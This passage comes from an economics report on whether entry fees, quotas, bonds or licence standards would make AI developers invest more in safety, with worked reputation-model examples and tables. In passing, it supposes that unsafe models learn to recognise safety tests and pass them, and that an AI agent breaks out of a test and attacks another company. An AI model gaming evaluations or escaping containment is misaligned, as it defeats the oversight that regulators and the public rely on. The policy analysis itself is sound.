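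How much output grows depends on demand. Suppose people's benefit from AI services rises with the logarithm of output, so that each doubling of output adds the same benefit. Output then more than doubles, even though the number of entrants falls by 46%. Counting new developers is therefore a misleading way to judge the fee, because most of the lost entrants are unsafe and were reducing total output. The number of safe entrants rises by 13%.

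### How large a fee is worth charging

In the example, every entrant is safe once the fee reaches *C*. Raising the fee further cannot increase the share of safe entrants, but entrants still have to recover the fee, so the price rises and output falls. If the fee exceeds about 4.3*C*, output is lower than it would be with no fee.

The general formula for this ceiling is C(r + δ)/λ. It follows from the limit of V_L/V_H as newcomers' reputation approaches 100%. In that limit, V_H is y(1)/(r + δ) and V_L is y(1)/(r + δ + λ), so their ratio is (r + δ)/(r + δ + λ), which is a half in the example.

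The 2012 working paper is inconsistent on this point. In the main text, Atkeson and colleagues write that the ratio rises to 1 under all three kinds of news, which would mean that no finite fee could make every entrant safe. In the appendix, they give a limit below 1 for bad news. In a 2011 draft, they state explicitly that the ratio stays below 1 under bad news and that a finite fee is enough. The ceiling should be checked against the version published in 2015 before it is used in a real proposal.

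The ceiling also depends on the working paper's assumption, part of its definition of bad news, that an accident ruins even a perfect reputation. If buyers who were completely sure that a developer was safe ignored even an accident, an unsafe developer with a perfect reputation would have nothing to fear, and some unsafe developers would always enter. The working paper's assumption seems more realistic.

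The required fee is higher when accidents take longer to reveal unsafe developers. If an unsafe developer has an accident only once in ten years, λ is 0.1. Making 80% of entrants safe then requires a fee of 1.76C instead of 0.84C, and making all of them safe requires 2C. The required fee also rises when developers don't last as long, because a safe developer has less time to profit from its reputation. At the original accident rate, raising r + δ from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the fee needed to make all entrants safe from C to 1.5C.

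A higher safe share of entrants does not always mean that buyers are better informed. With the slower news and no fee, the share is 42%, compared with 38% in the original example, because unsafe newcomers gain less from waiting for trust to grow and so enter only if they start with more of it. But those that enter also stay in business longer, so the safe share of developers in business falls from 65% to 59%. V_H − V_L falls from 0.94 to 0.37, so output is much lower.

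### When safe developers can prove themselves

Under good news, only a safe developer can produce convincing proof of its safety, which it does at a rate of λ a year. Proof raises its reputation to 100% permanently. Without proof, a developer's reputation declines, because buyers take the absence as a sign that it may be unsafe. Unsafe developers start to leave when their reputation falls to the exit threshold, which is 50% in the example.

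Higher initial trust from buyers now benefits an unsafe developer more than a safe one. A safe developer expects to prove itself before long, so it depends less on the trust buyers give new developers, whereas an unsafe developer has only that trust to rely on. The table uses the same rates as before.

| Fee | Safe share of entrants | V_H | V_L | V_H − V_L | Price of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
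| None | 50% | 2.50 | 0 | 2.50 | 0.40C |
| 0.16C | 65% | 2.82 | 0.39 | 2.44 | 0.41C |
| 0.70C | 80% | 3.54 | 1.46 | 2.08 | 0.48C |
| 13C | 99% | 4.90 | 4.55 | 0.35 | 2.86C |

A fee still improves the mix of entrants, but each improvement reduces output, and raising the safe share by the last few percentage points requires a very large loss of output. Even so, Atkeson and colleagues prove that some positive fee increases welfare. The loss of output is negligible at first. A fee of 0.02C raises the safe share from 50% to 55% and, with logarithmic benefits, cuts output by only 0.1%. It also reduces the investment needed for each unit of output by just over 1%, because fewer unsafe developers are offsetting the work of safe ones.

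The best fee may be small, however. With logarithmic benefits, and *r* and δ at 0.1 each, it is about 0.15C, which makes roughly 65% of entrants safe. A fee of 0.70C, large enough to reach 80%, would leave people worse off than no fee. Under bad news, the best fee would be well above 0.70C. An analyst who is wrong about the kind of news could therefore recommend a harmful fee.

### When the news is continuous and noisy

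Atkeson and colleagues represent a steady stream of noisy news as Brownian motion, a random path with a slight drift. The path tends to drift upwards for safe developers and downwards for unsafe ones, but chance can move either path the other way for a while. The ratio of the drift to the noise measures how much buyers learn.

A small fee raises both quality and output in this case. Close to the exit threshold, a better starting reputation helps a safe developer more than an unsafe one, because the safe developer's reputation is likely to keep rising while the unsafe one's will probably soon fall back. Near the top, the same improvement helps an unsafe developer more. A safe developer there has little left to gain, but an unsafe one can benefit from unearned trust for a long time, because buyers who are almost certain it is safe change their minds slowly. Past some point, therefore, a higher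 fee still improves quality but reduces output.

In their published 2015 article, Atkeson and colleagues conclude that entry taxes always strengthen the effect of reputation on investment and improve welfare, despite their effects on prices and production. This holds for some positive fee, but not necessarily for every fee, and the gain may be small. In the working paper, they expect regulation to help most when news is moderately informative. When buyers learn very fast, the market already works well, and when they learn almost nothing, a fee has little effect on output, although output is then so low that even a small increase could matter.

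### Adding a subsidy to the fee

A fee alone never achieves the full-information outcome. In the bad-news example, the lowest price it can produce is 0.40C, twice the full-information price of 0.20C. Atkeson and colleagues show that a regulator that can also observe sales can get as close to the full-information outcome as it likes by adding an output subsidy. The subsidy raises the earnings of safe and unsafe developers in the same proportion, so it does not affect the quality equation. The regulator can therefore use the fee to set quality and the subsidy to set output.

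With a fee of *C* under bad news, the subsidy would have to double what developers receive, with buyers paying 0.20*C* and developers getting 0.40*C*. If δ is 0.1, the fees would cover half of the subsidy. Under good news, a 99% safe share would require a fee of 13*C* and a subsidy that multiplied developers' receipts by 14. The working paper states that the required subsidy grows without limit as the safe share approaches 100%, which is true under good news but not under bad news.

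Atkeson and colleagues interpret this result as a problem of commitment rather than information. Each buyer pays what a developer's service seems to be worth today. All buyers would gain if they could promise to pay extra for a long clean record, because more developers would then invest in safety, but no single buyer has a reason to promise this. Long contracts can partly solve the problem. For example, a hospital group might agree to a five-year contract in which the price rises after each year without an accident. If such contracts were common and enforceable, the case for an entry fee would be weaker.

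### Why a quota is usually a worse tool

Atkeson and colleagues claim in a footnote, without proof, that a quota can never do better than an entry cost or raise output. The reasoning is easiest to see if developers must build their systems before applying for a place.

Suppose a government gives places away by lottery, and ten developers apply for each one. As in the bad-news example, a place is worth $184 million to a safe developer and $84 million to an unsafe one. A safe developer would have to spend $100 million in advance for a one-in-ten chance worth $18.4 million, so it won't apply. An unsafe developer spends nothing for a chance worth $8.4 million. The quota's high profits therefore attract only unsafe applicants. A fee prevents this by taking the full $84 million an unsafe entrant could expect to earn.

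The claim looks doubtful if developers can wait to invest until they have won a place. A winner would then earn $84 million whether it invests in safety ($184 million minus the $100 million investment) or not, so it is indifferent, as it would be under the fee. A suitable cap would produce the same safe share and output as the fee, including the rise in output under bad news. The winners would keep the $84 million unless the government auctioned the places.

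Even then, a quota is less reliable because the safe share depends on demand, which it does not under a fee. With logarithmic benefits, a cap that made 80% of entrants safe would stop having any effect if demand halved, because fewer developers than the cap allowed would want to enter. The safe share would then fall back to 38%. If demand doubled instead, the cap would block output that a fee would allow. Officials would have to keep revising the cap, in a market where demand is hard to forecast.

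### Why wasted costs are different

Paperwork that costs an entrant 0.84C would also make 80% of entrants safe, but unlike a fee, it uses up resources. Entrants would spend an average of 0.80C each on safety, which is less than the paperwork would use up.

An entry restriction whose cost produces nothing useful might still be worth having. In the bad-news example with logarithmic benefits, the gain from better quality and higher output is larger than the waste, so people are better off than with no restriction. In the good-news example, even the best fee adds so little that wasting the same amount of resources would do net harm. A cost that produces nothing useful therefore needs much stronger evidence in its favour than a fee does, and an analyst should estimate how much of a proposed licence's cost would reach the treasury.

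### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that developers are too small to influence prices. A real market may have only a few large developers, and a fee that deters one of them could let the others charge more. The model also gives every entrant the same capacity, while real developers vary greatly in size. A flat fee of $84 million might be trivial for a developer with billions in sales but prohibitive for one that serves a few hundred clinics, no matter how careful the smaller one is.

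Entrants in the model can always raise money for an investment that will pay off. In practice, a safe start-up may be unable to convince lenders that it is safe, for the same reason that it cannot convince buyers. An entry fee would then select for wealthy backers rather than for safety.

Atkeson and colleagues compare long-run outcomes, after the market has settled. A new fee would not apply to developers already in the market, many of which would be unsafe. Buyers would learn which ones are unsafe only gradually, so average safety would take years to improve. In the bad-news example, where δ is 0.1, an unsafe developer stays in the market for a little over three years on average.

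In the model, safety is also a single decision that requires no later effort, and all the harm from unsafe service falls on buyers. Both assumptions matter greatly for AI, and later sections relax them.

### What this implies for AI developers

Atkeson and colleagues do not discuss AI, but we can infer from their entry conditions that the cost of training a model may already act as a fee. A fee works because safe and unsafe entrants both have to pay it and cannot get it back, and any other cost with these properties works in the same way. If *K* is the part of the training cost that a developer cannot recover on leaving, the conditions become V_H·U′(Y) = C + K + F and V_L·U′(Y) = K + F.

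Suppose a frontier developer must sink $1 billion into training, and safety would cost another $100 million. The training cost *K* is then 10 times the safety cost *C*. This is far above the ceiling of *C* in the bad-news example, so every entrant would already be safe. A fee of $84 million would raise the price of output by about 8% without improving safety.

Suppose a company can enter by adapting a freely available model for $2 million, and safety would cost $10 million. With no fee, about 43% of entrants would be safe. A fee of $6.4 million would raise that share to 80%. An entry fee may therefore increase the share of safe entrants only slightly at the frontier, but by more where entry is cheap.

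Only money that an unsafe developer has to sink counts towards *K*. A developer that buys $1 billion of chips and can resell them for $600 million has sunk $400 million. An unsafe developer may also be able to enter more cheaply, for instance by training its model on a rival's outputs. If it can enter for $50 million while a careful developer spends $1 billion, the training cost no longer acts like a fee, and the $950 million difference is an extra cost of being careful.

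Leading AI developers spend heavily on training, so the fast-news example would predict that nearly all of them invest fully in safety. Yet none of them earned more than a C+ in the AI Safety Index. The grades are imperfect evidence of investment, but they fall far enough short of the prediction to need an explanation.

Buyers could plausibly be slow to learn about accidents. In the model, λ is the rate of accidents that buyers trace to a developer and act on, which may be far below the rate of all accidents. If an unsafe developer suffers such an accident only once in a hundred years, the ceiling is 20C. With a training cost of 10C, half the ceiling, only about 50% of entrants would be safe, compared with 49% if entry were free, because almost all of the improvement comes near the ceiling. A fee that doubled the cost of entry could make a large difference in principle, but it would also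 make AI services much more expensive. Faster and more traceable reports of accidents would lower the ceiling.

If customers would stay even after an accident they could trace, λ is effectively zero, V_H equals V_L, and neither a training cost nor a fee gives a developer any reason to invest. The available data on business customers do not rule this out.

To judge a proposed fee, an analyst needs estimates of the safety investment *C*, the cost *K* that every entrant already sinks, and the rate λ at which buyers discover and punish unsafe developers. If *K* is already above C(r + δ)/λ, the fee will only reduce output. If *K* is below that threshold, the difference is the largest fee worth considering under bad news, and under good news the best fee may be a small fraction of *C*. The estimate of λ should come from the market segment where the fee would apply. A fee could change investment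 most among small developers, because they pay the least to enter. But they probably also get the least press coverage, and buyers may take longest to find out which of them are unsafe.

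## Predicting the effect on safety effort after entry

A developer that built its first system carefully can still cut corners later. It might shorten the tests on its next release, or launch a month early to beat a rival. Buyers notice only afterwards, if at all, so the developer saves money now but puts future profits at risk, and an entry restriction changes how much profit that is.

### The rent condition

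Suppose a trusted developer earns a rent of *R* a year. Cutting safety for a year saves it *s*, and there is a chance *d* that buyers find out by the end of the year and leave for good. At an interest rate of *r*, a rent that starts next year and never ends is worth *R*/*r* today. The developer stays careful if the saving is no larger than the expected loss:

s ≤ d × R/r, or R ≥ r·s/d.

Cutting safety every year leads to the same condition, because the developer faces the same choice again each year that nobody finds out.

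If *s* is $20 million and *r* is 10%, a developer that is certain to be found out needs a rent of $2 million a year to stay careful. If the chance of discovery is 10%, a developer needs $20 million a year.

Cutting safety tests short saves time as well as money. If a product earns $240 million in its first year, launching it a month before the tests are complete brings in roughly $20 million.

The condition comes from two economic models of the early 1980s. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) models a market in which every buyer learns of every instance of cheating. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) calculates how much more than cost buyers must pay for quality they cannot see. An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), also covers buyers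 who may miss a cut in quality or notice it late.

The table shows how the required rent changes with the assumptions. Unless a row gives a different value, *s* is $20 million and *r* and *d* are both 10%.

| Assumption | Rent needed ($m a year) |
|---|---|
| Buyers have a 10% chance of finding out | 20 |
| Buyers are certain to find out within a year | 2 |
| Buyers are certain to find out, but only after three years | 6.6 |
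| Only half of the rent disappears when buyers find out | 40 |
| Buyers leave, but come back after two years | 115 |
| The developer has a 10% chance each year of leaving the market for other reasons | 44 |
| The developer needs a 30% return | 60 |
| The rent grows by 5% a year | 10 (next year) |

By this measure, the delays in disclosure in 2026 did little harm alone. If buyers were certain to find out after 97 days, the time between the Medicare intrusion and its announcement, a rent of about $0.5 million a year would be enough. A low chance that buyers find out, or a mild reaction when they do, matters far more than the delay. Business customers showed little sign of leaving OpenAI or Anthropic after the 2026 incidents, so the higher figures in the table may be more accurate.

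A restriction that raises the rent makes a developer more careful only if the rent crosses the threshold. If the threshold is $20 million, raising the rent from $15 million to $25 million would make the developer careful. Raising it from $10 million to $15 million, or from $25 million to $40 million, would increase the developer's earnings without changing how careful it is.

A restriction can also lower the threshold. If there is a 10% chance each year that a better newcomer drives the developer out, the developer has less future profit to protect, and the threshold is $44 million instead of $20 million. Keeping newcomers out would remove that risk, although established rivals could still overtake the developer.

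An entry fee does not appear in the condition because a developer cannot recover it by maintaining its safety effort. The fee changes later effort only through its effect on rivals. A bond affects effort directly, because the developer forfeits it if buyers discover that safety effort was cut. With a 10% chance of discovery, a bond of about $200 million would offset a $20 million saving from cutting safety effort, even if the developer earned no rent.

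### Why the premium can survive free entry

Klein and Leffler argue that even with free entry, newcomers cannot eliminate the rent by undercutting developers that charge more than their costs, because buyers would refuse the lower price. A developer that earns no rent has nothing to lose by skimping on safety, and buyers who understand this will not pay it for quality. Entry therefore cannot push the price below the lowest level that keeps a developer careful.

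In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers share everything they learn, so a firm that cheats one customer loses them all. But if the price only covers the cost of good quality, the firm loses no profit when its customers leave, so it cheats. Klein and Leffler call the premium above cost "protection money".

A higher price also makes cheating more tempting if a careless firm can sell more. According to Klein and Leffler, some premium will still be high enough to deter cheating unless, at an interest rate of 5%, a cheating firm could add more than 20 times its honest output. They say the premium fails for money, because printing more of it costs almost nothing. An AI model is also cheap to copy, but every answer uses computing power, so a careless developer could expand only as far as its chips allowed.

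If the price cannot fall, competition has to use up the profit in some other way. In Klein and Leffler's model, firms spend money on things they cannot resell, such as advertising or an expensive sign, until a new firm would expect no profit. With a required rent of $20 million and an interest rate of 10%, each developer would spend $200 million on its brand. The developer cannot recover that money whether or not it later cheats, but buyers who see the spending can infer that it expects large future profits, which it would lose by cheating.

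Equipment that a firm cannot resell serves the same purpose. If a developer spends $200 million training a model that it can sell for many years, it must earn $20 million a year above its running costs to make a 10% return. In the example, the fear of losing those earnings is enough to keep it careful. But AI models become outdated quickly, and a developer that loses its customers no longer has to pay to train the next model. It therefore stands to lose only the money it has not yet recovered from the current one.

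In Shapiro's model, early losses use up the profit instead. Buyers do not trust a newcomer, so it has to sell careful work at the price of careless work. If buyers always learn the quality within a year, the newcomer loses $20 million in its first year and then earns $2 million a year, which is worth $20 million at the start. If they have only a 10% chance of learning it each year, the newcomer loses $20 million a year for an average of ten years before it can earn its $20 million rent. So a developer that is losing money today may still have a valuable reputation to protect.

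An entry fee does little for safety in these models. Suppose each developer would otherwise spend $200 million on its brand. With a fee of $50 million, it would spend $150 million on its brand, and its price and safety investment would stay the same. If the fee rose above $200 million, the price would have to rise to cover it, but developers that were already careful would not become more careful. A tight quota would also raise prices, and the developers allowed in would keep the extra profit.

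The fee might still save resources, because the public receives it, whereas some advertising is pure waste. Klein and Leffler mention in a footnote that a government could in principle tax such advertising without weakening it as a signal, provided buyers knew the tax rate. They add that advertising also gives buyers useful information about products, which makes the right tax hard to find.

High quality is also possible in other models of free entry. In Allen's *Reputation and Product Quality* (1984), the price equals average cost but exceeds marginal cost, and no firm undercuts it because buyers would expect poor quality. Rasmusen's *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (1989) shows how free entry and fixed costs together determine the price and the amount each firm sells. Rogerson's *Reputation and Product Quality* (1983) finds that higher fixed costs can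 raise quality. In his model, fewer customers leave good firms dissatisfied, so these firms have more customers and can spread a fixed cost over more sales. An entry fee might help careful developers in the same way.

Klein and Leffler also describe a case in which limiting competition helps. When customers do not realise how large a premium they need to pay for quality, independent retailers may skimp on it and damage the manufacturer's brand. The manufacturer can limit the number of retailers so that each earns enough to maintain quality. The brewer Coors appears to have acted similarly, giving wholesalers exclusive territories and controlling retail prices so that they would keep its unpasteurised beer cold. An AI provider could likewise limit which companies may build products on its model.

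### When competition for customers destroys the premium

Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, argues that buyers will not always distrust a low price. A developer's incentive to be careful now depends on the prices it expects to charge later. A temporary discount need not weaken that incentive, and it may attract customers who increase the developer's future profits.

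Suppose a customer costs $100 a year to serve carefully and $80 to serve carelessly. If the interest rate is 10% and buyers always find out about carelessness, a price of $102 is just enough to keep a developer careful. A developer with 1,000 customers offers $101 for one year, attracts another 1,000 customers, and then goes back to $102. It earns $2,000 in the year of the discount, the same as before, and $4,000 a year from then on.

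Buyers have good reason to trust the developer offering the discount. Cutting safety for 2,000 customers would save it $40,000 but lose it future profits worth the same amount, so it is still just willing to be careful. But every rival can make the same offer, so the price of $102 will not last. If competition pushes it down to $100, no developer has future profits to lose, and buyers can no longer expect careful work. Kranton concludes that there may be no stable outcome in which firms produce high quality.

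The argument fails if the new customers do not stay. If half of them leave when the discount ends, the developer's future profits are worth only $30,000, less than the $40,000 it could save. Buyers should then distrust the discount, and the price floor holds. The discount is also unprofitable if serving the new customers requires too much extra capacity, such as chips and data centres. An analyst should check whether customers who start buying from an AI developer during a price cut are still buying from it a year later.

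Shapiro avoids the problem by assuming that buyers refuse to trust a newcomer that charges less than the floor. Kranton points out that Shapiro himself acknowledges this belief is not fully rational, because newcomers in his model are better on average than buyers expect.

Kranton's formula also covers unstable demand. The premium must rise in proportion to the ratio of a firm's largest possible number of customers to its average number, because a firm can save the most by skimping when it is busiest. A developer whose customer numbers sometimes reach twice their average therefore needs twice the premium it would need if demand were steady.

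Firms can protect the premium by punishing those that cut prices, either through an association or by starting a price war. Kranton thinks this somewhat supports professional bodies that limit entry in the name of quality. But firms that can jointly keep the price at $102 may also be able to keep it at $120, which would not make them more careful.

Competition may also reduce the rent gradually. In a Cournot model, each firm decides how much to supply, and the price falls as total supply rises. Suppose each of *n* developers earns 900/(n + 1)² million dollars a year after paying for safety, and the required rent is $20 million. Five developers would each earn $25 million and stay careful, but a sixth would reduce each developer's earnings to $18.4 million, too little to keep them careful. A quota of five would therefore keep developers careful if free entry would bring in a sixth.

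The right number depends heavily on how often buyers find out. In the same example:

| Chance of discovery | Required rent ($m) | Most developers that stay careful | Rent of each ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 20 | 2.04 |
| 20% | 10 | 8 | 11.1 |
| 10% | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 5% | 40 | 3 | 56.3 |
| 1% | 200 | 1 | 225 |

If officials think the chance of discovery is 5% when it is really 10%, they will allow three developers even though five would have been just as careful. Better detection can also replace the restriction. Raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 11% lowers the required rent to $18.2 million, so all six developers stay careful.

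A mild restriction costs little in this example. Given the linear demand curve used to calculate these profits, cutting the number of developers from six to five reduces the combined gains of buyers and developers by $3.3 million a year, before counting any improvement in safety. Cutting the number from five to two reduces those gains by another $37.5 million a year and does not improve safety.

The result also depends on whether the saving from cutting safety work grows with sales. Dropping a research programme saves a developer the same amount however many customers it has, whereas ending checks on customers' requests for misuse saves more if it has more customers. If this second kind of saving is $20 million for each developer in a market of five and shrinks in proportion to its sales, developers would stay careful with six in the market but not with seven. Excluding rivals does less to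 protect this kind of safety investment, because the remaining developers are larger and each could save more by cutting it.

### Why a protected developer may lose too little

The analysis so far assumes that buyers leave a developer when they find out it has cut safety, so the developer loses its whole rent. If a restriction leaves only one developer, buyers may have no alternative. In the Cournot example, a monopolist earns $225 million a year, far more than the $20 million required to sustain safety effort. But if an accident would reduce its profit by only 5%, it would lose about $11 million a year, which is less than the required $20 million, so it cuts safety.

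The threat of switching in Hörner's model matters most when buyers already trust a developer. Suppose again that careful developers have an accident in 5% of years and careless ones in 10%. If buyers are 99% sure that a developer is careful, one accident lowers their estimate only to 98%. A monopolist's customers will still pay almost as much as before. But if rivals offer a similar product at the same price, even a one-point difference gives customers a reason to switch, so competition gives a trusted developer a stronger reason to stay careful than a monopolist has.

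To combine this effect with the Cournot example, assume that customers who learn of an accident choose again at random among all *n* developers, including the one that had it. That developer keeps 1/*n* of these customers, and its profit falls in proportion to the number it loses.

| Developers | Profit of each ($m) | Share lost | Profit at risk ($m a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 0% | 0 |
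| 2 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 3 | 56.3 | 67% | 37.5 |
| 4 | 36 | 75% | 27 |
| 5 | 25 | 80% | 20 |
| 6 | 18.4 | 83% | 15.3 |

With a threshold of $20 million, developers stay careful if there are between two and five of them, but not if there is only one or if there are six. A quota that reduced the number from six to four would therefore improve safety, but an exclusive licence would not. Dana and Fong also argue in *Product Quality, Reputation, and Market Structure* (2011) that an intermediate number of firms may be best at sustaining quality.

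The best number of developers depends on how easily customers can switch. If staff training or custom software ties most customers to one supplier, a developer will lose few of them after a safety failure, even if it has many rivals. The threat of losing customers is then already weak, so keeping newcomers out weakens it only a little. Such ties also make it harder to win customers with a discount, which helps preserve the price premium in Kranton's model. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the cost of switching alone whether a restriction would make developers more careful.

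### When one accident damages every developer

After an accident, buyers may trust all developers less. Klein and Leffler point out that when customers cannot tell which firm made a product, a firm that lowers quality reduces sales for the whole industry. An accident can have the same effect when customers know which developer caused it but take it as evidence about the technology.

Suppose an accident would cost the industry $600 million in profits, shared equally among developers. A developer that cuts safety saves $20 million and raises the chance of an accident by ten percentage points, which costs the industry an expected $60 million. With five developers, each bears $12 million of the expected loss it causes, which is less than it saves, so all five cut safety. Together they save $100 million and lose an expected $300 million. With two developers, each would bear $30 million of the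 loss it caused, so neither would cut safety.

Each additional developer also makes it more likely that a rival's accident will ruin the industry's reputation. Suppose each rival has a 5% chance a year of causing an accident that permanently destroys every developer's rent. With one rival, a developer needs a rent of about $32 million to stay careful. With four rivals, it needs about $70 million, because there is a 19% chance each year that a rival's accident will destroy its rent even if it has been careful.

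In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1996) argues that when buyers know little about each member's own record, newcomers to a group inherit its bad reputation and have less reason to behave well. Poor conduct can then continue after the original offenders have gone. If careless AI developers ruined buyers' trust in the industry, removing them might not restore it.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) applies the idea of shared reputation to AI. He argues that leading developers face a collective action problem because an AI accident comparable to the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage all of them. This is plausible for a disaster of that size, though the 2026 incidents had no visible effect of this kind on business customers.

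Reducing the number of developers has substantial drawbacks as a way to deal with shared blame. If investigators can quickly show which developer was responsible and what it did wrong, buyers can punish that developer and keep trusting the others. An analyst can roughly estimate how much blame is shared by checking whether rivals' sales rise or fall after one developer's accident.

### Safety investment along the AI supply chain

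Many companies pay a provider for access to an AI model and use it in their own products instead of training their own. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single provider and several competing firms that deploy its model. In one example, travel agencies use a chatbot that might give customers bad legal advice.

The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safer, which benefits every firm. Each firm then negotiates a fee, decides how much to spend on extra safety training for its own product, and competes with the others. Accidents cost the firms money through lost reputation or penalties, and more training data makes accidents less likely. Each firm adds to the provider's work until the following cost is as low as possible:

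A·b/(safety data)^β + λ × (the firm's own data).

Here *A* is how much the firm's profit falls when its costs rise, *b* determines how expensive accidents are, β is how quickly extra data reduces them, and λ is the price of data.

Tsoy finds that the deploying firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The firm gains from winning those customers, but the industry as a whole does not. With five firms, moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, each firm aims for about 53% more safety data than would be best for joint profit.

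Tsoy compares competing firms with the same number of firms acting together, so this result does not show the effect of adding firms. Adding firms can reduce how much each one invests. With the same values, each of five firms aims for about 17% less safety data than each of two, because it sells less and so gains less from reducing its costs. A restriction that removed some firms could therefore raise investment by those that remained.

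The provider may invest too little in safety because it pays the full cost of the work but receives only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose it charges a subscription and captures half of the benefit, the firms do some safety training of their own, and the usefulness of its data to them grows with the square root of the amount. The provider then produces about a quarter as much data as would be best for the industry. The firms make up the difference, so their products are as safe as they would otherwise be, but the industry pays more for that safety.

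A provider with more customers invests more, because one improvement helps all of them. Total safety can therefore fall as the first few deploying firms enter, while each firm's investment shrinks, and rise later as the provider takes over the investment. Limiting the number of deploying firms could raise safety in a small market and lower it in a large one. Safety can thus be lowest at an intermediate number of firms, whereas in the Cournot example with disappointed customers it was highest at an intermediate number.

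Tsoy also considers several providers, assuming that firms cannot easily switch between them. Competition then lowers the providers' fees but does not change safety investment, so keeping new providers out would raise existing providers' profits without making their models safer. But his main model does not give a provider a reputation of its own to lose, so it leaves out the main reason to expect a restriction on providers to help.

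The model also assumes that each accident costs the deploying firm money, whether or not buyers could have detected poor safety work beforehand. If customers rarely hear about accidents, *b* is smaller and firms invest less. With β at 1, reducing *b* to a tenth of its value lowers each firm's target amount of safety data by about two-thirds. Tsoy also assumes that the firms are alike and that access to the AI model does not let one of them drive the others out of business. This last assumption may not hold in an industry that AI changes quickly.

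Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and studies smaller errors, such as toxic replies or bad advice, that become predictably less frequent as training data increases. His results are therefore most useful for judging restrictions on companies that put chatbots into ordinary products. They are of little use for judging the risk that an AI agent breaks out of a test and attacks another company, because no deploying firm bears the loss from that accident and more training data may not reduce the risk as predictably.

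## Judging a licence or minimum safety standard

An entry fee keeps out only those unsafe developers that expect buyers to discover they are unsafe. A licence standard can also keep out unsafe developers whose danger buyers would never notice, provided the licensor can detect it, for instance through weeks of expert testing.

Suppose buyers learn nothing about safety, so the right to sell is worth the same amount, *V*, to safe and unsafe developers. The licensor uses the test from the earlier example, which passes 95% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. Investing in safety raises a developer's chance of getting a licence by 65 percentage points, so the developer invests if 0.65*V* is at least the cost of investing, *C*. If *C* is $100 million, the licence must be worth at least $154 million for the developer to invest.

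Even this licence needs an application fee, because unsafe developers would otherwise keep applying. If applying were free, an unsafe developer would have a 30% chance of gaining $154 million and would risk nothing. A non-refundable fee of $46 million removes that expected gain, while a safe developer still breaks even.

How much a licence must be worth before developers invest in safety depends heavily on the quality of the test. If unsafe models learn to recognise the test and 80% of them pass, the licence must be worth $667 million. Free retakes also weaken the test. With three independent attempts, an unsafe developer's chance of passing rises from 30% to 66%, and the licence must be worth $292 million.

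A government that cannot measure safety may still see which developers stay in business. In a 2010 draft, Atkeson and colleagues suggest that it could charge firms early and pay them later, because low-quality firms are more likely to have left by then. In the earlier bad-news example, a promise of $100 million to every developer still trading after five years is worth $37 million to a safe entrant and $14 million to an unsafe one. If safety tests are poor, a partly refundable fee may work better than a licence.

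### Why unregulated quality is too low

Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), the standard economic analysis of licensing, extends Akerlof's lemons model. Sellers differ in quality, buyers see only the average quality, and better sellers have higher costs, partly because they could earn more elsewhere. Each seller's quality is fixed, so a standard changes who sells but not how much any seller invests.

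For example, suppose 100 developers have safety scores ranging evenly from 0 to 100. Each can make one sale, at a cost in dollars equal to its score, and the price is:

80 + 1.4 × average score − 1.3 × number of developers selling.

With no standard, the 50 developers with the lowest scores sell. Their average score is 25 and the price is $50, which just covers the costs of the best of them. A developer scoring slightly above 50 would offer a service worth about $85, $35 more than the average one. But buyers cannot recognise the better service and will pay only $50, so the developer stays out. Leland shows that this problem is general in markets where buyers cannot verify quality.

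### When a minimum standard helps

The table shows what happens in the example if a licensor can measure the scores and refuses developers below a minimum.

| Minimum score | Developers selling | Average score | Price | Buyers' gain | Sellers' profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 25 | $50 | $1,625 | $1,250 | $2,875 |
| 20 | 55 | 47.5 | $75 | $1,966 | $1,513 | $3,479 |
| 40 | 60 | 70 | $100 | $2,340 | $1,800 | $4,140 |
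| 60 | 40 | 80 | $140 | $1,040 | $2,400 | $3,440 |
| 80 | 20 | 90 | $180 | $260 | $1,800 | $2,060 |

A minimum of 20 excludes the 20 worst developers. Buyers then trust the remaining ones more and pay more, which attracts 25 better developers, so sales rise. Once the minimum reaches 40, every developer above it is selling, and raising it further only reduces supply.

The standard helps here because a point of safety costs $1 and is worth $1.40 to buyers. If buyers valued a point at only 60 cents, a minimum score of 20 would reduce the total gain from $1,840 to $1,490, because it would exclude developers who score low on safety but are cheap and worth more to buyers than they cost. So a minimum standard does not necessarily improve matters, even when quality is too low.

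According to a summary of Leland's model by the blog Healthcare Economist, the case for a licence is stronger when buyers care a lot about quality, their demand responds little to price, and better quality costs little to provide. A hospital that uses AI to check drug doses probably meets the first two conditions, while a company that uses it to suggest slogans probably meets neither. A single standard for both could therefore help the hospital and harm the company.

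Leland's conclusions also depend on better sellers having higher costs. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, finds that if better sellers have lower costs, the market does not necessarily supply too little quality, and a licence is not always desirable. This may apply to some AI developers, since a skilled engineering team might build systems that are both safer and cheaper to run. Low prices would then drive out careless developers first.

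### When good developers are scarce

In Leland's model, a higher price attracts better sellers. Berk and van Binsbergen (2019), in *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions*, study the opposite case, in which the number of skilled sellers is fixed and a higher price attracts only charlatans, who cannot deliver what they sell. They find that removing charlatans makes buyers worse off, because the price was already lower to reflect the risk of hiring one, and having fewer sellers raises it by more than the added safety is worth to buyers.

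Suppose ten safe developers and ten charlatans each offer one service, and 40 buyers value a genuine service at amounts ranging evenly from $100 to nothing. The 20 buyers who value it most each buy one. The price is $25, half of what the last of them would pay for a genuine service, because only half the services are genuine. Together the buyers gain $250. If the government exposes the charlatans, only ten services remain. The price rises to $75 and the buyers' gain falls to $125, even though every service is now genuine. The total gain, ignoring sellers' costs, rises from $750 to $875, because the genuine services go to the buyers who value them most. The safe developers gain more than this $125 increase, since both the buyers and the charlatans lose.

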